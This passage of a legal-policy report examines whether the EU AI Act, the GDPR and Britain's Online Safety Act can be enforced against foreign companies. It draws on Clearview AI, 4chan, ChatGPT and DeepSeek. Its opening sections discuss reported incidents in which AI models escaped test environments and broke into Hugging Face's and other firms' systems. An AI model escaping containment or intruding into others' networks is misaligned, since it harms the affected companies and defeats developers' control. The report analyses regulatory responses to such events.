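Another weakness of the theory is that if the Act applies only from the moment of escape, the company had no duty under it to assess the risk beforehand, when an assessment would have been useful. The escape could at most trigger duties to report and repair the damage. To hold OpenAI responsible for a poor risk assessment, the Commission has to show that the Act already covered the model, or another model involved, before the test went wrong.

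### Four ways to cover internal use

Pistillo (2025) examined this question before the intrusions in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. "Internal deployment" means making a model or system available for use within the developer's own company, whether or not the developer later releases it. Pistillo finds four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering internal systems.

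Clause (a) applies to providers that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so no outside customer is required. If a San Francisco company gives its engineers in Dublin an internal coding agent, it has arguably put that agent into service in the EU. This is the most natural of the four readings, but it applies only if someone uses the system in Europe, and Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear.

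The same clause covers placing a system on the market, which need not involve a sale but must be part of a commercial activity. The EU regulation on products linked to deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo infers that giving a system to one's own staff in Europe might qualify as placing it on the market. He has doubts about this, because placing on the market would then mean almost the same as putting into service.

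Under clause (b), the Dublin engineers, or the subsidiary that employs them, could be deployers of a system their colleagues built in California. That status alone would not require them to test the model for systemic risk, because a deployer's duties concern how it uses a system.

Only clause (c), on output used in the Union, could apply when nobody in Europe has access to the system. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that automates its AI research abroad and sends the results to staff in the EU, who use them. The clause is harder to apply to an intrusion. The agent's commands affected Hugging Face's computers, but Hugging Face did not use those commands. For the clause to apply, one would have to argue that the agent was using its own output in Europe.

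### From a system to its model

All four readings concern systems, but the duties on systemic risk and incident reporting apply only to models on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo addresses this with Recital 97, which says that if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. An agent is a system in this sense because it combines a model with tools and permissions. So if the Dublin engineers use the agent, the company would also have to meet the duties for the underlying model. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would make little sense, since the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not those built on its most capable models.

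This argument relies heavily on a recital, Recital 97. Pistillo himself rejects a broad reading of Recital 109, on scientific research, because a recital cannot override an article. He could reply that Recital 97 only explains what "placed on the market" means, which EU law allows a recital to do. The company's lawyers would answer that a tool available only to its own employees is not on any market. The argument also works only if the company has placed the system on the market or put it into service, not if the system is covered merely because its output reaches Europe.

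The Commission's guidelines treat internal use differently, using a test from the same recital. According to *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, an internal model stays outside the Act only if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. A model that sorts a company's internal mail would pass this test, but one that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might not, and the company's case weakens as it relies more on the model. Still, failing the test does not obviously mean that the model is on the EU market, and a court could disagree with the guidelines.

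Andrš takes a similar view in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. She considers the question especially important for AI systems that create their own successors, since companies often use them only internally.

### The exemptions for research and testing

OpenAI calls its model a research model, and Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. A model with several purposes does not qualify, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

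He separates the two by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, as scientific research, and puts work to develop a product or scale up its production in a different category. By analogy, the AI Act's exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so they can study it, but not a model that helps the company use its chips more efficiently.

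Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is still used for science, and the GDPR's preamble counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A company could use both points to defend a broader exemption. But OpenAI would have trouble showing that its most capable internal models are only for science if it also uses them to develop products. The chemicals test would not help it much either, since it is hard to describe a model that breaks into another company's systems as being under controlled conditions.

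Article 2(8) is a better defence. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service, and the intrusions happened during tests. Pistillo agrees that the Act does not cover this stage, but he argues that any deployment, including an internal one, ends it. The AI Office can ask OpenAI whether its employees were already using the research model for their ordinary work when the test began. If they were, the exemption might no longer have applied.

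Article 2(8) also says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This gives the Commission only a weak argument, because the definition describes testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation in order to gather data. OpenAI meant its test to stay in an isolated environment. The argument is slightly stronger against Anthropic, whose tests had a live internet connection, though by mistake.

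The Commission may not need to settle any of this for the Hugging Face case. OpenAI contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with a "pre-release" model, which implies that Sol was already available. If Sol was on the EU market, its provider was subject to the duties for systemic-risk models and could not claim that the test came before release. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. A future intrusion could involve only models that nobody outside the company has used.

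### Three versions of the same intrusion

Three versions of a case show the differences. In each, an internal model belonging to the San Francisco company from the earlier examples runs on servers in California, escapes during a test and breaks into a French firm's network. In the first, only staff in California have ever used the model. In the second, engineers in Dublin also use it for their work. In the third, only staff in California use it, but it is an internal version of a model that the company already sells in the EU.

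| Argument for applying the Act | California only | Staff in Dublin | Version of a model sold in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company put the system into service | No | Yes | No |
| Company placed the system on the market | No | Arguable | No |
| A deployer is in the EU | No | Yes, for deployer duties | No |
| Someone uses the output in the EU | Weak, and only for system rules | Yes, but only for system rules | Weak, and only for system rules |
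| Model fails the guidelines' internal-use test | Arguable | Arguable | Unnecessary |
| Model is already on the EU market | No | No | Yes, if it counts as the same model |
| Escape affected the EU market | Yes, on the official's theory | Yes, on the official's theory | Yes, on the official's theory |

In the California case, the Commission has little to rely on except the internal-use test and the official's theory. The output clause would at most make the rules for systems apply. If the company uses the model to build products for Europeans, the Commission has an argument under the guidelines, but no court has considered it.

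The Dublin case is stronger because the company has put a system to use in the EU, which may bring the model under the AI Act through Recital 97. But if the Dublin engineers were only testing the model, the company could still invoke Article 2(8). The company could also avoid the issue by cutting off its Dublin office's access to the model, which would inconvenience a few engineers but would not protect the French firm.

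The Commission's case is strongest when the company already sells the model in Europe. Since the guidelines treat a provider's later versions as the same model, the company would have had to assess the risks of the internal version before the test. The company's lawyers would reply that this version had never been on the market. But if that argument succeeded, a company could avoid its duties by making a small change to a model and keeping the result in-house.

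The duties could cover the development of a model from a new pre-training run only if the company later released it in the EU. So the AI Office needs to know whether OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale in Europe. It can put such questions to OpenAI and Anthropic whatever the status of the internal model, because both companies sell models there. A laboratory with no European business could reply that it is not a provider under the Act.

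Even if the Act applies, the Commission's strongest order, withdrawing a model from the EU market, would do little about a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and switched to another. He suggests that regulators could require restrictions on internet access until a company has dealt with its safety problems. For an internal model, that would be more useful than a sales ban, but the AI Office would depend on the company's own evidence that the restriction was in place.

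### California's rule on internal use

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, avoids most of these difficulties. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models. This duty applies whether or not a model is on the market or has users in Dublin, so the San Francisco company has it in all three versions of the case.

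But SB 53 sets a high threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm on that scale. KQED reported that the law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, in which nobody was hurt. The maximum penalty is also far below the AI Act's, at $1 million per violation compared with 3% of turnover.

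SB 53 also requires developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. A regulator could learn about dangerous internal models from these summaries before anything goes wrong, but the law gives the AI Office no right to see them. The French firm's government has to ask California's officials what they have learned about the model.

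## Clearview AI and fines that could not be collected

Clearview AI, an American company, sells police forces a search engine for faces. An investigator uploads a photograph, and the software compares it with billions of pictures copied from the public internet, including many of Europeans. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in five European countries fined Clearview a total of about €105 million, but the company appears to have paid none of it.

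Clearview is a useful test of cross-border enforcement because it has so little presence in Europe. It is a Delaware company with its main office in New York, servers in Virginia and no establishment or clients in the EU or Britain, according to *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023). That ruling, by Britain's First-tier Tribunal, gives the fullest public account of the business.

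### How the GDPR covers companies abroad

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 3(2) extends it to companies with no establishment in the Union if they offer goods or services to people in the Union, whether or not those people pay, or if they monitor those people's behaviour that takes place in the Union. The law then covers any handling of personal data "related to" the offer or the monitoring.

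A San Francisco company that sells chatbot subscriptions in Lyon comes under the first ground. Clearview denied having European customers, so the authorities relied on the second ground. The AI Act's rules for models have no equivalent of that second ground.

Under Article 27, a company covered by either ground must appoint, in writing, a representative in a member state where some of the affected people are. Public bodies are exempt, and so is occasional processing that poses little risk. Like its counterpart under the AI Act, the representative is a local contact for the authorities, and members of the public can write to it too. But in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the High Court in London held that claimants cannot sue a representative for the company's breaches.

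### The fines and Clearview's answer

Clearview's programs visit websites and copy pictures of faces, along with the page address and any caption. An algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar faces, so the system can find likely matches quickly. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and, by one estimate, was growing by 75 million a day.

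In May 2021, as Fortune (2021) reported, European campaigners filed complaints about this with several authorities. The main decisions were:

| Country | Date of decision | Penalty | Other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete, appoint a representative |
| Britain | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9 million) | Stop collecting, delete |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete |
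| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete within two months |
| France | 17 April 2023 | €5.2 million | None; this was a penalty for ignoring the earlier order |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop, or pay up to €5.1 million more |

Austria's data protection authority did not fine Clearview. It told the company to delete one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, as the IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* reports.

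The French authority, the CNIL, tried hardest to increase the pressure on Clearview. It gave the company formal notice in November 2021, fined it eleven months later, and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay in obeying the order. When Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, the CNIL added €5.2 million, 52 days' worth, but the larger debt was no easier to collect.

Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* quotes the Dutch authority as saying that Clearview filed no objection to the fine and therefore cannot appeal. In a press statement published by Tech Monitor, Clearview said that it was not subject to the GDPR and that the decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable". So far, Clearview has been right about enforcement. CyberInsider reported in 2025 that outside Britain, where it had appealed, the company had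 neither paid the fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data.

American plaintiffs had more success. Under a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union in May 2022, Clearview blocked searches of photographs taken in Illinois and stopped analysing new ones that it could trace to the state. It also gave up its commercial clients. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a separate settlement that gives people in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. The plaintiffs took shares because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment.

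That stake implies that the whole company is worth about $225 million. The European fines total roughly half of that, so Clearview might have been unable to pay them even if an American court had ordered it to.

The Illinois settlement also shows that Clearview can exclude a territory, though only roughly. Clearview estimated in 2022 that 2% of its images carried data on where they were taken. For most of the others, it would have to guess from the website or caption whether the face belonged to someone in France.

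### The British case

Clearview fought the British fine in court, arguing mainly that the law did not apply to it. Between June 2019 and March 2020 it had let some British organisations try the service, and they ran 721 searches. By the time of the fine it had no British clients, and it argued that it was a foreign company helping foreign governments.

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner's decisions, ruled for Clearview on 17 October 2023. It accepted that the company's work related to monitoring people in Britain, since police elsewhere used the results to find out what those people had been doing. But the clients were foreign police and security agencies, and the Commissioner accepted that British law could not regulate a foreign government. The tribunal decided that the company's service for those governments was also outside the law's scope.

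The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision on 6 October 2025 in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), reading the exclusion narrowly. The exclusion covers activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, and a private company does not fall within it merely because its work overlaps with that of foreign police.

The judges also gave "monitoring" a broad meaning. Using software to collect, sort and store data so that someone can later profile a person may count as monitoring, even if no human is watching. A company can be covered because its data processing is related to monitoring by someone else.

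The law firm Ashfords, in its commentary *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), considers the case important for companies that train AI models on personal data. The decision could help a privacy regulator establish jurisdiction over such a company, but only if the company's work relates to profiling people, and training a chatbot on scraped web pages may not. It would not give anyone jurisdiction over a model's ability to write malware.

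The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law. On 19 December 2025, Clearview received permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

So far the British courts have considered only whether the law applies to Clearview. Even if the company loses every remaining stage of the case, the Commissioner will have a valid penalty against a business with no office, servers or clients in Britain. To collect it, he would have to ask for help in the United States.

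### Why foreign courts do not collect fines

An American court would probably refuse to collect a Dutch fine. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825, and courts in Britain and many other countries follow a similar rule. Dutch officials cannot seize a bank account in New York themselves because of the limit on enforcing law abroad, and this rule stops an American judge from seizing it for them.

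In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court said that a law is penal if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensating a person who was harmed. A data-protection fine paid to the state looks penal under this test. Damages awarded to a Dutch woman whose pictures Clearview copied would not, so the rule against enforcing foreign penal laws would not stop an American court from enforcing the award, though Clearview could raise other objections.

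Getting a judgment at home first does not solve the problem. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), Wisconsin had already won a judgment for penalties in its own courts, but the US Supreme Court looked at the underlying claim and still treated it as penal. Most American states have since adopted a uniform law on foreign money judgments that leaves out fines and other penalties. The 2019 Hague convention on recognising judgments excludes administrative matters, as the law firm Katten points out, so it is a doubtful basis for collecting a regulator's fine.

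One reason for the rule is that imposing a penalty is an exercise of state power, and a court that collected it for another government would extend that government's power into its own country. Judge Learned Hand gave another reason in a 1929 tax case. If courts enforced only some foreign public laws, they would have to decide which ones deserved it, and he thought that was a matter for governments. An American judge who collected a Dutch privacy fine might then have to explain why she would not collect a Russian fine on a platform for refusing to delete criticism of the war in Ukraine.

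Governments can make exceptions by treaty, and EU members have agreed to collect some of each other's fines. An agreement with the United States on AI penalties would remove the obstacle, but the US government has recently threatened tariffs over European technology fines, so such a deal seems unlikely soon.

### Directors and customers

With Clearview out of reach, the Dutch authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said in September 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine the company's managers personally. Biometric Update quotes him as saying that directors are liable if they know the company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so.

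On 28 October 2025, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. PPC Land reports that the complaint relies on Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, which makes some privacy violations a crime. Article 84 of the GDPR allows national penalties of this kind. According to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), noyb says executives could face jail. Prosecutors may decide not to act on the complaint.

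Extradition would be difficult even if prosecutors brought charges. American extradition treaties usually require an offence that both countries punish with more than a year in prison, and the maximum under Section 63 is one year. An executive would risk arrest mainly while travelling in Europe, much as the officer of the *Lotus* was at risk only after his ship had docked in Constantinople. Someone who runs a company with no European business can avoid going there. The head of a large AI laboratory, who meets European ministers and customers, would find that harder, but the AI Act's fines on model providers fall on the company, not its directors.

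Regulators had power over Clearview's customers in Europe. In February 2021, Sweden's data-protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the service. The Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that using it would be illegal. Such measures can stop European police from using Clearview, but they do not remove anyone's face from the database in Virginia.

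### How much an order can demand outside the EU

Deleting those faces would also change what an investigator in Brazil can find. The EU's Court of Justice considered in *Google v CNIL* (September 2019) how far an order may affect people elsewhere.

Europeans can ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. In 2016 the CNIL fined Google €100,000 for not dropping these links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google had removed them only from its European versions, though it had offered to hide them from anyone searching in the requester's country, whichever version they used.

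The court held that EU law requires Google to remove the links from its versions for all member states and, where necessary, to take measures that prevent or at least seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. EU law does not require worldwide removal. The court noted that many countries either do not recognise this right or balance it differently against the public's freedom of information. It added that EU law does not prohibit worldwide removal either, and that a national authority may order it after weighing the competing rights under its own country's standards. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in March 2020.

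The ruling would make it easier to defend a demand that a chatbot refuse certain questions from people in France, since the provider can filter by location. It helps less with demands that cannot be limited to Europe, such as an order to delete a face from Clearview's only database or to retrain a model that has the same weights everywhere. A regulator could argue that Google could satisfy the law by hiding links from Europeans, but that hiding a dangerous model from them would not protect them from someone who uses it elsewhere, though no court has ruled on that argument.

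Britain's Online Safety Act takes the narrower approach. According to RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026), it does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see.

### Ofcom and 4chan

The Online Safety Act is closer to an AI safety law than the GDPR is. It requires online services with users in Britain to assess the risk of illegal content and to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has tried to apply it to 4chan, a message board with no staff or servers outside the United States.

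4chan does have a British audience. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes Ofcom's evidence that the site advertised more than 20 million monthly visitors, over 7% of them British, or about 1.4 million people.

In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its written risk assessment, much as the AI Office might ask a model provider. 4chan did not supply it, and that October Ofcom fined the site £20,000, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom added £520,000, of which £450,000 was for having no proper age checks (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). When Ofcom renewed its demand for that sum, the site's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster (Scottish Legal News, *And finally… spin your wheels*).

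4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because foreign government agencies are normally immune from suit in American courts. The forums argued that an exception for commercial activity applied, but he found that Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses don't do. He also wrote that the forums were using American courts to attack Ofcom rather than to defend themselves against it.

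They may never need the shield. Contreras added that Ofcom would probably have to go to an American court to collect the fine, that 4chan could raise its constitutional objections there, and that American courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments. He did not have to decide these points, so his remarks do not bind other judges. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the remarks at length and regards the matter as finished. He is 4chan's lawyer, but he also quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might have to "accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

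Ofcom has had little more success collecting fines from other companies. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety reports 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million (Griffiths, 2026). Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount fined. Griffiths explains that Ofcom began with small, risky services, most of them overseas, and that some had set up in places where company registers contain little information about owners. He expects larger companies to be more likely to pay.

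Some sites responded to the law even though fines went unpaid. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the offending sites have blocked British visitors, while three have carried on unchanged. A site that blocks British visitors no longer exposes British children to its content, whether or not it pays. Ofcom cannot currently ask a court to block a site or cut off its British income solely because a fine is unpaid, but it would like that power.

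Byrne also says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. He has an interest in making his clients look exceptional, and the platforms that did not refuse may not have complied either. Even so, regulators mostly fine companies that have already failed to cooperate, so the share of fines paid is a poor measure of how many companies obey.

Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would strengthen the American response by removing the immunity that protected Ofcom and letting Americans sue foreign regulators over censorship orders. An instruction to change a chatbot's answers might well count as a censorship order. A request for a risk assessment sounds less like censorship, but 4chan invoked the First Amendment after Ofcom asked it for one.

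### Companies with more to lose

Clearview had no European sales to lose by ignoring its fines. A large AI provider has a European business to protect, and probably assets there that a regulator could seize through the ordinary courts. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a judgment for the debt and send bailiffs, a process Griffiths calls "relatively straightforward".

Large AI companies also sell to banks, hospitals and government departments, which would be reluctant to buy from a supplier that is openly breaking European law. Clearview's clients are police and security agencies in other countries, and a Dutch fine is unlikely to worry them. Clearview's record is therefore weak evidence that a company like OpenAI or Google would refuse to pay. It is better evidence that developers earning little in Europe could ignore the AI Office as easily as Clearview ignored the CNIL.

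Leaving a market prevents more harm in some cases than in others. When a website like 4chan blocks British visitors, it stops most of the harm that Ofcom is responsible for preventing. Clearview had ended its British trial two years before the Commissioner fined it, but people in Britain were still in its database, because the company needed their photographs and didn't need them as customers. Similarly, if a frontier AI provider left Europe, people elsewhere could still use its model against European targets.

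## Orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Unlike Clearview, most chatbot providers want users in Europe and Asia, so regulators there can threaten to cut off access to their services. This can take days, while a fine takes years. Privacy authorities in Italy, Germany and South Korea have tried this against OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with very uneven results.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

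On 20 March 2023, a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop handling the personal data of people in Italy. A later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), recounts the Garante's concerns that OpenAI had not properly told people what it did with their data and had no evident legal basis for training models on it. The Garante was also concerned that ChatGPT sometimes produced false statements about real people and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it.

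The Garante addressed its order to OpenAI and did not involve Italian internet companies. OpenAI itself then blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records, and did so within a day. The company had no Italian office and had founded its Irish subsidiary less than a week earlier. It could probably have kept the service running for months while its lawyers argued. It presumably complied because other European authorities were watching and it wanted to stay in Europe.

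The block was easy to get around. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user in Milan appear to be in another country, and many Italians installed one. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, stayed available. An Italian programmer put up a substitute called PizzaGPT, which passed questions to OpenAI through its API. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked more than 8,000 people in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site where programmers store their code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for evading internet blocks rose.

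On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven, and ChatGPT returned the same day. The company had published an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data and linked to it where people signed up. Users could now refuse to let OpenAI train on their conversations. New users had to enter a date of birth, and existing ones had to confirm that they were old enough. OpenAI also gave users across Europe, not only in Italy, a form to object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion.

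OpenAI fell short on one of the seven requirements. The Garante wanted a tool that let people have false statements about themselves corrected, or their data deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and that people could use the deletion form or send an email. Unlike editing a web page, correction meant changing individual facts in a trained model, which OpenAI could not do reliably.

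The last two conditions fell due after the service was back, and OpenAI was slower to meet them. It did not choose an age-checking system, run by an outside company, Yoti, until 29 September. It was also supposed to agree with the Garante on a publicity campaign telling Italians that it had probably trained on their data. Instead it gave the Garante an interview by its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica* and some newspaper advertisements. The Garante objected strongly, and the two were still arguing about it in late June. These two conditions were also harder to meet, so the dates don't prove that OpenAI lost interest once it had its Italian users back. But the Garante had given up its best means of pressure by letting the service return before all its conditions were met.

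### The fine in Rome

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision adopted on 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. It also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had not shown a legal basis for training, had informed people poorly, had not checked ages and had never run the campaign the Garante had ordered earlier. OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, which would put that revenue at about €750,000.

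OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In March 2025 the judge suspended it on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, which OpenAI did in May (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Italy would therefore have had no trouble collecting the money if it had won, which distinguishes the case from Clearview's.

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's whole decision because the Garante was not the right authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company whose data processing affects people in several member states answers to the authority of the state where it has its main or only EU establishment. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its penalty proceedings and almost nine months before it imposed the fine.

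The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were over by that date, and it had sent Ireland its files on those that were continuing. The judge disagreed. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless someone has already taken a final decision. She added that a court would otherwise have to check whether each violation had ended before it knew who was allowed to investigate it.

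The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects Ireland's authority to take up the original allegations. The firm adds that any national authority may be able to act against a foreign provider until it has a recognised EU establishment, and afterwards normally only one can. A subsidiary in Dublin therefore gives Europe something to seize, but it also removes most European privacy regulators' ordinary power to act against the company. Those regulators can still take urgent temporary measures, which might permit a block like the one in 2023. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission is their only supervisor.

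### "Not in the Italian market"

In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot reached millions of phones within days. The Garante sent the company questions on 28 January. DeepSeek's two companies replied a day later that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

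On 30 January, officials confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that the website still opened in Italy and that people who had already registered could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was clearly offering its service to people in Italy. It ordered the companies to stop processing those people's data, with immediate effect and no end date, and opened an investigation. It also found that DeepSeek had appointed no EU representative, kept users' data in China and published its privacy policy only in English.

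DeepSeek had removed the app before the order, which seems to have changed little at first. Dataconomy's *The first stone Italy blocks DeepSeek over data privacy concerns* (2025) reports that some Italians who had already downloaded the app still got answers from it. If DeepSeek disobeyed, the Garante could impose fines or ask prosecutors to act, but either step would have to be enforced against a company in China.

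Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, had more success with a smaller demand. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not clearly warn users that its answers could be false. Before the case, users saw only a generic notice that they were dealing with an AI system, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The AGCM accepted binding commitments from DeepSeek in December 2025 and closed the case, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* mentions a 120-day compliance period before possible fines.

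Within a year of denying that it was in the Italian market, DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian under its chat window. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports similar commitments from the French company Mistral and a Turkish chatbot service. DeepSeek probably agreed because adding a line of text was easy and the AGCM made no finding of infringement, whereas the Garante's objections would have forced it to rethink where it keeps its data.

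### Berlin writes to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for such transfers, or withdraw its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* (Matussek, 2025) reports that Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. She instead warned Apple and Google that DeepSeek was illegal.

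On 27 June Kamp sent notices about the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. BlnBDI's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025), her office's press release, gives her reasons. The app had a German description and worked in German, so the GDPR applied. The EU has never recognised China's data protection as adequate, and DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was safe there from the Chinese authorities. Kamp therefore considered the app illegal content.

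Anyone can send an Article 16 notice, and a public authority's notice has no special force. The platform must review it promptly and decide what to do. A platform that knowingly leaves illegal content online can become liable for it, but a notice establishes that knowledge only if a careful company could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A notice about counterfeit handbags might meet that test, but one based on Chinese surveillance law and the GDPR's chapter on transfers probably does not. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticises the approach because it could turn Apple and Google into something like judges of complex privacy disputes.

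Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* quotes Google as saying in August that it did not intend to remove the DeepSeek app, while Apple had not answered. By the end of the year both had refused, according to BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*. Kamp planned to complain through the stores' complaint procedures and, if that failed, might go to an out-of-court dispute body. Her office still calls the notices a pragmatic approach, but Germans could still download the app.

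### Ten weeks in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission obtained the most cooperation from DeepSeek. It sent the company questions on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted on 14 February that it had paid too little attention to Korean law when it launched. The commission advised it to stop new downloads while it fixed the problems, and on 15 February DeepSeek removed the app from Apple's and Google's Korean app stores. The website and copies already installed on phones continued to work, and the commission could only advise those users not to enter personal information.

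In April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the text of users' questions, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek told the commission that it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's interface. It stopped sending the questions there on 10 April. It also wrote a privacy policy in Korean, let users opt out of having their questions used for training, and introduced an age check. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the questions already sent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a pause of about ten weeks.

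It isn't clear why DeepSeek responded so differently to the Korean and Italian regulators, which both dealt with it in the same week. The Korean regulator offered it a way to return to the market, as Italy's Garante had done with OpenAI, while the Garante's DeepSeek order had no end date and no list of conditions. DeepSeek may also have cared more about Korea, where it had well over a million users by the end of January.

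| Case | Who cut off access | How quickly | What the provider changed | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI | Within a day of the order | Privacy notices, objection form, training opt-out, age questions | Bing, the API, ChatGPT by VPN |
| DeepSeek in Italy | DeepSeek, for the app only | Within a day of the first letter | Little at first; later a warning in Italian for the consumer authority | Website and installed apps |
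| DeepSeek in Germany | Nobody, since Apple and Google refused | No effect by the end of 2025 | Nothing | Everything |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | DeepSeek, for new downloads only | About two weeks after the first questions | Data transfers, privacy policy, training opt-out, age check | Website and installed apps |

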